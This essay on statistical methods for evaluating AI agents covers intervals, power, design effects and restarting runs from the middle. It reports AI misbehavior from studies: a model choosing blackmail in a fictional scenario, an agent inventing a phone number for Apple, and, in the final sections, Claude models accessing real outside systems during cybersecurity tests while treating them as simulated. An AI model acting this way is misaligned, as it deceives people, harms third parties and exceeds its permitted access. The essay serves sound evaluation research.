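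Cutting finished runs short to simulate a lower turn limit is fair if the agent did not know the limit. If the harness tells the agent how many turns remain, a run with 100 turns may differ from one with 50 from the start. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a study of agent memory on assigned questions, distinguishes applying a stricter limit to finished runs from announcing a different limit, which changes the agent's behavior. The study also reran some questions with a higher step limit. The final scores barely moved, but the mix of failures changed substantially, so checking only the final scores can miss the effect of a limit.

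Some apparent behavior is only a formatting failure. In the public-service study, Google's Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in either environment, but for different reasons. In the sandbox, the harness could not read 54.7% of its turns as valid actions. In the scenarios, it made only 0.02 invalid actions per run, so it was using the interface correctly and still produced nothing. Only the scenario result provides much evidence of what the model does when free to choose. The researchers reported every comparison between the environments both with and without Gemma.

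Faults on the provider's side can look the same. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test that sent the same questions to open models through several providers. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others rejected requests because they had received too many. Epoch AI scored those errors as wrong answers to show how much the choice of provider matters. In an open-ended run, a reader could easily mistake an empty reply for an agent with nothing to say. The harness should record errors and unreadable output as such, and the rule for excluding failed runs should also state how often to retry.

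### Model version and sampling settings

A model's name often doesn't identify what ran. Companies can update a model without changing its name, and several companies may host the same open model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists ways their versions can differ, including how much text the model accepts, what safety software surrounds it and how much the host has rounded its weights to save memory. Settings can also fail to reach the host. Epoch AI found that one host did not receive the setting for how much a model should reason, so the low, medium and high levels performed the same.

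Researchers who run the model themselves can keep it completely unchanged between runs. Alisch and colleagues identified the weights and server software by a digest, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does, so all ten repetitions of their world used exactly the same model. They listed the sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.6, but did not fix any seeds. They used the variation between worlds to judge which results were stable.

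With a company's closed model, a researcher can only record the exact identifier and the dates. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, does this for every model it tested. One host withdrew its copy of DeepSeek-V3 before the researchers could recheck their results, but the weights were public, so they used the same version through another service. Kozachek and Srivastava could not do that when their provider stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4. They switched to Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own coding program, which accepts neither a temperature nor a seed. The later Claude runs therefore differ from the earlier ones in model, harness and possibly sampling, and any of these could explain a change in Claude's behavior.

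Sampling settings should also be fixed, because defaults vary. Epoch AI compared four programs that give models the same science exam and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Szeider used temperature 0 for GPT-5 and Grok 4, 0.1 for o3, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.2 for the Claude models, with three runs each. GPT-5 built projects in all three runs, which might reflect a strong habit or the low temperature, since low temperatures reduce variety. Grok 4 behaved differently in each run at the same temperature, so temperature cannot be the whole explanation. Using one temperature for every model, where the provider permits it, rules out different settings as a reason for differences between models.

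### People and outside events

A person who answers an agent's messages during a run influences the run. Szeider's agents could message an operator, who was supposed to reply briefly and only when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 sent 0.7, so some models received far more human input than others. The replies also changed what the agents did next. After the operator questioned a link that an Opus 4.1 agent had drawn to Gödel's theorems, the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. Later it asked about their interaction in terms of game theory, and the operator answered, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". The agent then began writing about how limits create meaning.

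The operator partly shaped the final theme of these exchanges. Sending the same reply to every message in every run would still let the agent ask, but would remove most of this influence. If the study needs a real person to reply, the researcher should mark each reply in the transcript and separately count any behavior that appears only after a reply.

Automatic messages can also affect an agent's behavior. Szeider's harness warned an agent when its reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next. The warning rarely appeared in these short runs, but in longer ones it could disrupt the repetition a researcher wanted to measure.

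Some questions do require an environment that changes. In the world that Alisch and colleagues built, every agent's messages became events for the others, so the researchers could not hold one agent's surroundings fixed. Instead, they restarted the entire world from identical conditions and treated each world as one repetition. Repeating whole worlds takes a lot of computing power. Ten worlds took about 700 hours of simulated time, with 32 high-end graphics processors serving the model. The researchers also gave the personality tests to saved copies of the agents, outside the running world, so that the questions could not affect the agents' later behavior.

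## How many runs are needed and how far repeats differ

Runs of the same setup differ by chance, so the rate of a behavior in any set of runs only estimates the true rate, which is the rate that endless repetition would give. If 3 of 15 runs turn philosophical, the true rate might be 20%, but it could also be 8% or 40%. More runs narrow the range, and a researcher can estimate beforehand how many runs are needed to support a particular claim.

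### The margin of error around a rate

If $k$ of $n$ runs show a behavior, the estimated rate is $\hat p = k/n$. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If many researchers repeated the study and each calculated a 95% interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. With few runs, fewer of them do. If the behavior appears in 3 of 15 runs, the formula gives a lower limit below zero. If it appears in none of the 15, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though fifteen runs can't rule the behavior out.

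Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the shortfall by simulating 80,000 small evaluations whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 observations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which works backwards from possible true rates. For each candidate rate $p$, it asks whether the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. The rates that pass form the interval:

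$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids approximations. Its lower limit is the success rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the success rate at which $k$ or fewer would.

| Runs with the behavior | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
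|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 15 | −0.2% to 40.2% | 7.0% to 45.2% | 4.3% to 48.1% |
| 20 of 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 17.5% to 22.5% | 17.6% to 22.6% | 17.6% to 22.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 43.9% to 100% | 29.2% to 100% |
| 0 of 18 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 17.6% | 0% to 18.5% |

The choice of interval method matters a lot with three runs and hardly at all with a thousand. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes it wider than necessary for most rates. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval for routine use. The exact interval seems better for ruling out a particular rate. Halving the width of any of these intervals takes about four times as many runs.

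### When a behavior never appears

If every run has the same chance $p$ of showing a behavior, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs needed to be fairly sure of catching the behavior.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
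| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same equation gives the highest rate still consistent with seeing no events in $n$ runs. At the 5% level, that rate satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so $p$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 runs without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. The upper limit of the exact interval is a little higher, about $3.7/n$, because that interval puts 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.

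A clean result is therefore good evidence against common behaviors but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much it should sway someone undecided between two possible rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean trials cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of what they were. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials cut those odds only to 0.77 of what they were. A single genuine event is enough to show that the behavior is possible.

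These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of showing the behavior, which usually isn't true when runs are spread over several prompts or tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 34.4% of its assigned tasks per attempt. If each task had a 34.4% chance, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so repeated attempts added fewer newly solved tasks than the equal-chance calculation predicts. Someone looking for a rare behavior in open-ended runs may likewise gain more from new prompts and folders than from many more repeats of old ones.

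### Comparing two models

Telling two rates apart takes more runs than estimating one, since both estimates are uncertain. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. Power is the chance that the study detects that difference if it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. With true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar p$, the number of runs for each model is approximately

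$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 10% and 20%, the numerator is about 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, which gives 199 runs per model.

| True rates | Runs per model at 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

With 100 runs in each group, as in the invented study of philosophical agents, the chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would be only about one half. The full 398 runs would cost about $20 at the public-service study's price of $0.05 per run, so there is little reason to run fewer when the runs are short and the model is cheap.

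In the invented study, 30 of 100 runs without a task turned philosophical, against 28 of 100 with one. Bowyer and colleagues describe an easy way to put a range on such a difference. The researcher first assumes that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Given the data, the first rate then has the distribution Beta(31, 71) and the second has Beta(29, 73). The researcher draws a few thousand pairs of values from the two distributions, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the middle 95% of the differences, which here runs from roughly −10 to +14 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with the lack of a task having no effect, and also with it raising the rate by ten points. If the true rates were 30% and 28%, detecting the difference would take about 8,100 runs of each kind.

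Studies of assigned work need similar calculations, but in these studies "one run" often means a pass through a whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 coding tasks takes 9 passes per agent, and that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes, or 18,000 attempts. The noise varies a good deal between settings. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which examines methods for improving agents automatically, calculates that detecting a 3.4-point gap, the median margin reported in nine papers, would take 5 independent runs of each method on one benchmark and 23 on another. Detecting a 1.2-point gap would take between 33 and 181 runs, depending on the benchmark. A small pilot is the best way to find out how noisy a new setup is, although ten or fifteen runs give only a rough idea.

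### Three runs per model

Szeider's 2025 study from TU Wien is probably the best-known experiment on agents without a task, and it is a good example for applying these intervals. Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. The agents could only store and search memories and send messages to an operator. Szeider read the results and found three patterns of behavior.

In "systematic production", the agent gave itself a project and worked through it in stages, like the o3 agent that designed an algorithm based on ant colonies. In "methodological self-inquiry", it ran experiments on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes instead. It called the failed prediction an "exciting discovery" and planned to predict broader categories of action next time. In "recursive conceptualization",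 the agent philosophized about its own nature. One Opus 4.1 agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after all its planks are replaced, and decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
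| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Szeider describes some models as "deterministically" adopting one pattern. GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each followed a single pattern in all three runs, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extends down to 29%. A model that built projects only half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight, so the data are compatible with either a fixed habit or a mild preference.

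The weaker claim that models differ has more support. If the model made no difference and every run were equally likely to follow any of the three patterns, one model's three runs would match with probability 1/9, and three or more of the six models would have matching runs only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the labels are correct. Szeider drew the categories from the same 18 transcripts they were used to classify, and at least one case was borderline. The Grok run labeled "systematic production" built a simulation of emotions that Szeider says had "philosophical undertones".

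The intervals also apply only to runs at the study's low temperatures, which may have made the repeats more alike. The operator had some influence too. Early in the Gemini run, the operator explained that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. When the agent chose emergence as its topic, the operator supplied examples and mentioned the controversy over emergence in AI. The agent built its picture of itself from this material. Operator influence is less of a concern in the o3 runs, because those agents sent fewer than one message per run on average.

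Szeider also reports that in 18 runs no agent asked for more capabilities, tried to persist beyond its session, or complained about its limits. The exact interval for 0 of 18 reaches 18.5%, but this bounds the average rate across six quite different models. Each model had only three runs, and 0 of 3 is compatible with a rate as high as 71%. The agents could have asked the operator for more tools, so the absence of such requests is some evidence of how they tend to behave. The absence of attempts to persist is weaker evidence, because an agent that can only edit its memory and send messages has few ways to try.

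Later work has not filled the gap. In *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, a lecture from March 2026, Szeider (2026) calls the patterns "stable" and "reproducible" based on the same 18 runs. The slide that assigns models to patterns omits Grok 4, the one model that showed all three. Szeider also presents a newer experiment with 80 runs, ten for each of four models in each of two conditions. It tested whether agents' reports of their own discomfort could be trusted, by having them submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason. Because these agents were given a task, the experiment doesn't show what agents do when free to choose. Ten new runs of GPT-5 without a task, all ending in projects, would raise the lower limit for that pattern from 29% to 69%.

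### Why turns do not count as extra runs

The 750 turns in fifteen 50-turn runs are not independent observations, because each turn depends on the ones before it. An agent that is philosophizing at turn 20 will probably still be doing so at turn 21, so turn 21 adds little information.

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, because neighbors tend to give similar answers. Their measure of the similarity is the intraclass correlation, $r$, the share of the total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. If $r$ is 0, two turns from one run are no more alike than two turns from different runs. If $r$ is 1, all the turns in a run are the same. With $m$ turns in each run, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

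$$1+(m-1)r$$

For 15 runs of 50 turns each and a within-run correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$. The 750 turns carry about as much information as $750/15.7$, or 48, independent turns. Longer runs barely help, because 15 runs of any length carry no more information than $15/0.3 = 50$ independent turns. Doubling the number of runs doubles the number of equivalent independent turns from 48 to 96.

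An interval's width grows in proportion to the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which widens the interval by about 22.5%. A design effect of 15.7 makes the interval almost four times as wide.

Language-model data can have large design effects. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models name in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. In the newer experiment in Szeider's lecture, the chart of changes in reported discomfort has 159 measurements for Grok 4, from a condition with ten runs per model. If the correlation within a run were 0.3, the same calculation would make those measurements equivalent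 to about 29 independent ones.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows how findings can change when an analysis accounts for dependence between turns. It uses 202 conversations between people and language models, labeled for manipulative behavior. When all turns were treated as independent, 65 associations between a text measure and a label passed the usual test. Only 35 of them still passed once the analysis allowed for dependence. One association had seemed secure because it rested on 11,395 pairs of turns.

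The similarity between neighboring turns depended on the measure. It was highest for running totals, since each value contains all the earlier ones, and a count such as "files written so far" would have the same problem in an agent run. The overall failure rate of 46% shouldn't be applied to other data, because one user supplied 79% of the turns, and when Schessl repeated the analysis on three public collections of human conversation, between 0% and 5% of the findings failed. Researchers have to estimate the correlation from their own transcripts.

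### Resampling whole runs

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to reduce each run to one answer, such as whether it became philosophical, and use a Wilson interval. The bootstrap is more convenient when the quantity of interest is a share of turns or an average per run. It treats the collected runs as a stand-in for all possible runs and draws new sets from them.

Suppose five runs of 50 turns contain 0, 0, 2, 10 and 38 philosophical turns, or 20% of all turns. The researcher draws five runs at random from this set, putting each one back before the next draw, so the same run can appear more than once. The share of philosophical turns in the new set might be 5% or 36%. The researcher repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the shares as the interval, here about 1% to 50%. Resampling single turns, or using the usual formula on 250 turns, would give about 15% to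 25%. Most of the philosophical turns came from one run, and only resampling whole runs accounts for the chance that another five runs would include none like it.

The unit to draw is the same as the unit to count, so for Alisch and colleagues' simulated societies it would be the whole world. Sometimes there are two levels. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compares conversations between different pairs of models. It first draws pairs, then conversations within each pair. In one comparison with only five distinct pairs, this made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as those from drawing conversations alone.

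With very few runs, even the correct bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow, because five or ten runs seldom include the full range of what could happen. It also fails when a behavior never appears. Kozachek and Srivastava report bootstrap intervals for the share of runs in which each model produced something. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 32.2% of 180 runs, with an interval of 25.6% to 38.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in 180 runs, and its interval is 0.0% to 0.0% because resampling zeros gives only zeros. By the rule of three, Gemma's rate could be as high as 1.7%.

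### Running the same study twice

All these intervals describe only chance variation within one set of runs. Checking for anything that changes from one week to the next requires repeating the study. Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one part of theirs, the prompt "Do what you want." in the participatory-budgeting folder. They ran all ten models again with the same 15 seeds, for a total of 150 runs.

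| Model | Produced something, first time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Apertus-8B | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Mistral-Small | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 15 each | 0 of 15 each |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (different service) | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

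The last two rows are not true repeats, because the researchers had to reach Gemini through another service and replace one Claude model with its successor. For the other eight models, the results were broadly similar. Those that had produced almost nothing did so again, and the two most productive remained so. Across all ten models, the two rankings correlated at 0.85. But Llama went from about half its runs to all of them, which could not have happened if the seeds had fixed the runs.

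Fisher's exact test measures how surprising that jump is. In the two sets together, 7 of Llama's 30 runs produced nothing, and all seven were in the first set. If it made no difference when a run took place, the seven could have fallen anywhere among the 30, and the chance that all of them would land in the same set is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{15}{7}}{\binom{30}{7}} = 2 \times \frac{6{,}435}{2{,}035{,}800} \approx 0.006$$

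That would be strong evidence if Llama had been the only model of interest. But Llama was singled out because it changed the most of ten models, and multiplying by ten to correct for this gives about 0.06. Counting only the eight models that should have stayed the same gives 0.05. Something other than chance probably changed for Llama between the two sets, but the evidence is borderline. Apertus changed in the same direction, though its change alone would be unremarkable (about 0.1).

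A seed fixes only the random draws, and only if the service supports it. Rounding differences on the provider's hardware can still change a token and, with it, the rest of the run. An unannounced model update could change the underlying rate being measured as well as individual runs. Sharing a seed also doesn't match up runs under two different prompts, because the same random numbers applied to different probabilities soon produce unrelated text.

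Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable runs, and it may change the behavior being studied. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated passes through their coding tasks varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings, and for several agents they varied more. One agent's success rate also fell from 31.4% at the recommended settings to 20.4% at temperature 0.

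Llama's jump also casts doubt on an earlier result that seemed to show an effect of wording. In the same folder, Llama had produced something in 8 of 15 runs with the original prompt, "Do what you want.", and in 10 of 10 and 8 of 10 runs with two rewordings. Since the original wording gave 15 of 15 in the repeat, a difference between batches of runs could explain much of the gap. To separate the two effects, a researcher can run all the wordings in the same period and in random order, and include some runs of one unchanged setup in every later batch. If the rate in those control runs changes, something other than the wording has changed.

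### Behaviors too rare to sample

A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 runs will almost certainly not appear in a study of a thousand runs, but it would appear regularly in a product used millions of times a day. Several methods are meant to estimate such rates from samples of practical size. All come from tests of single answers or short exchanges rather than long open-ended runs, and each relies on an assumption that can't be fully checked against the data.

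A prompt that has never produced a behavior may still have some probability of producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. For some behaviors they calculated it directly from the model's token probabilities, and for others they estimated it by sampling many answers to each prompt. They then examined how the highest elicitation probability among the prompts grows as the number of prompts increases.

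To extrapolate, they convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the top end of many distributions has one of a few standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel shape, the share $S$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

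Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ prompts, they find the score at which $S = 1/n$ and convert it back to a probability.

Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.1, or a probability of about 5% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and once more gives about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

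The forecasts were fairly accurate. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, in tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72%. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

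In a test closer to agent behavior, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the bad option's highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no sampled prompt had made the bad option more likely than not, which are the cases where someone would need a forecast. They add that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open situations.

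The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones, an assumption that fails if users change their habits or attackers adapt. It also assumes that the sample reaches far enough into the extremes for the straight line to hold. A line fitted to ten points is unstable, and the forecasts include no margins of error. The researchers could check extrapolations only up to a factor of a thousand.

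Applying the method to open-ended runs would be expensive. When the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, they used 10,000 prompts with at least 100 answers each, or at least a million answers in total. A million agent runs at $0.05 each would cost $50,000, and most runs on current models cost more than $0.05. The method might be affordable for a behavior that appears within the first turn or two.

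Other methods make the rare behavior more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. An answer that the alteration made 100 times more likely counts as one hundredth. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internals. In a long agent run, the weight would also be a product over thousands of tokens, so a few runs could determine the whole estimate.

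*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behavior in stages, using only the model's answers. If a tenth of prompts lead to fairly long answers, a tenth of those lead to very long ones, and a fifth of those lead to extremely long ones, the overall probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.002$, and each stage is common enough to measure. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. The behavior has to vary by degree, as length and repetition do, because the method needs intermediate stages, which a yes-or-no outcome such as whether an agent emails a stranger doesn't have.

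The resulting probability also depends on the set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues use a second language model to generate prompts from random numbers, and their estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. They present the numbers as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use. A rate from open-ended runs likewise depends on the prompts and folders the researcher chose, and adding more runs doesn't remove that dependence.

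## When a run is too long or costly to repeat

Kozachek and Srivastava could afford 2,400 runs because each was short and cheap. Other runs last for days and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and some behavior appears only in runs that long. A researcher who can afford only a few can read each one closely or restart it many times from a point in the middle. The published examples here all come from assigned work, but both methods can also be used on open-ended runs.

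### The case for a few long runs

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving agents a small number of long, messy, real-world tasks and studying the records in detail. In one of its examples, Claude agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000, so a hundred repeats would cost about $2 million.

Their own first test cost about $1,000. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, for $25, then spent ten days checking whether Apple had approved it. During the wait, it began, unprompted, to hand the checks to helper agents and keep shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. A test that ended at submission would have missed that change. The researchers also found in the log that the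 agent had given Apple an invented phone number, although it had asked them for help with its login details in the same run.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a large sample is needed only to measure average performance. A single success is enough to show what an agent can do under good conditions, and it gives companies and governments time to prepare before the ability becomes common. With so few runs, people can also step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent. The researchers did so five times in the app test, and the agent was at fault in only one of those cases.

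One success in one run is very weak evidence of reliability, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that single-run tests can't rank models, because repeated runs of one agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Human help also makes it hard to tell how much the agent did alone, and the internet changes between tests. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention, reporting costs and publishing the logs, partly because the first readers of a log of hundreds of millions of tokens will miss things. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who present software for analyzing long runs in *Transect*, acknowledge that better reading tools don't make up for having too few runs.

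Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that success would prove its ability whether or not it knew. This argument is weaker for open-ended runs, because researchers usually want to know what an agent tends to do, not the best it can do, and knowing about the evaluation could change its other behavior. They had also told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the phone number.

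### Restarting a run from the middle

Resampling here means generating new continuations of an existing run, unlike the bootstrap, which only redraws finished runs. The researcher chooses a point in a transcript, gives the model everything up to that point and lets it continue. Doing this 100 times shows how often the model repeats what it originally did. The researcher can then edit one piece of the earlier text, such as the contents of a file, generate another 100 continuations and compare the two rates.

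The environment has to restart from the chosen point too. If the harness saved a copy of the files and memory at that point, the agent can continue from there. Otherwise the researcher can either collect only the model's next output or have another language model simulate the tool results.

Let $h$ be the history, meaning everything in the transcript before the restart point, and let $B$ be the behavior. Restarts estimate $P(B \mid h)$, the chance of the behavior given that particular history. The rate across full runs is an average over all the histories that could have occurred:

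$$P(B) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(B \mid h)$$

A hundred restarts from one transcript estimate only one term of this sum. They are independent samples of what happens after that history, but not of the agent's behavior in general. By the design effect from the previous section, 100 restarts with a correlation of 0.3 give about as much information about the overall rate as three independent runs.

Restarts are more useful for finding out which parts of a run affected its outcome. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested four models in a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. For each model, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Removing statements about the model's own survival hardly changed how often it chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive.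 Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. The researchers sometimes had to remove an idea several times because the model brought it up again later.

### A lucky stop and a withdrawn explanation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its archives. The models were working on assigned exercises, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

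In one run, an unreleased research model entered an outside system and then stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the continuations. The original decision was probably lucky, so the transcript alone could mislead readers into thinking that this model stops once it realizes a target is real. The researchers also replayed an earlier stretch in which the model had tested whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that the internet was a simulation in 75% of the replays, so its original mistake was not a fluke.

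The 5.5% applies to ten actions, not to a whole run. If every block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the behavior, the behavior would end within 100 actions in 43% of runs and within 500 in 94%. But if the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that carries on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The researchers then edited the transcript. In some versions they also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning, a technique called prefilling.

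| Change to the transcript | Stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's details look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral opening is the right comparison for the other two openings, because inserting any text may change what the model does next. The jump from 14% to 100% is far too large to come from inserting text alone. So the model responded to whether the target was real, but it stopped reliably only when the researchers put the conclusion into its reasoning.

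The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, took such statements largely at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. If the model acted because it believed nothing was real, evidence to the contrary should have made it act less.

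Anthropic tested this by sampling continuations from two points in the run, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just before it committed to its plan. When signs of a real system were added at the second point, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped the model from following the original plan, and it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of continuations.

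Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased toward conclusions that let it continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own words. It revised its view partly because of the edited restarts and partly because fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool results one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. This evidence doesn't settle what the model believed, because the model may have needed near certainty before it would stop, and the added signs were still consistent with a very good simulation.

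Edits can also separate two explanations that predict the same behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and carried on. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's system, from 69% of continuations to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and in most of those continuations the model only read data. For this model, permission seems to have mattered more than whether the target was real.

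Anthropic lists weaknesses in the method. The edits and simulated tool results can't fully reproduce the original environment, and a model may misbehave in a continuation partly because the transcript already contains misbehavior. Language models also graded the outputs, and people couldn't check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. It is also less certain about its resampling results than about what it learned from reading the model's reasoning and asking the model questions.

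### Choosing the restart point

Moving the restart point by a few turns can change the result. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, and the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of continuations. The figure was 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. In the research model's transcript, the researchers added instructions that let the model end an impossible task without penalty. It always ended the task within four turns when restarted at the point where its assigned target went offline, but did so within ten turns only 40% of the time when restarted later, while it was debating whether the internet was real.

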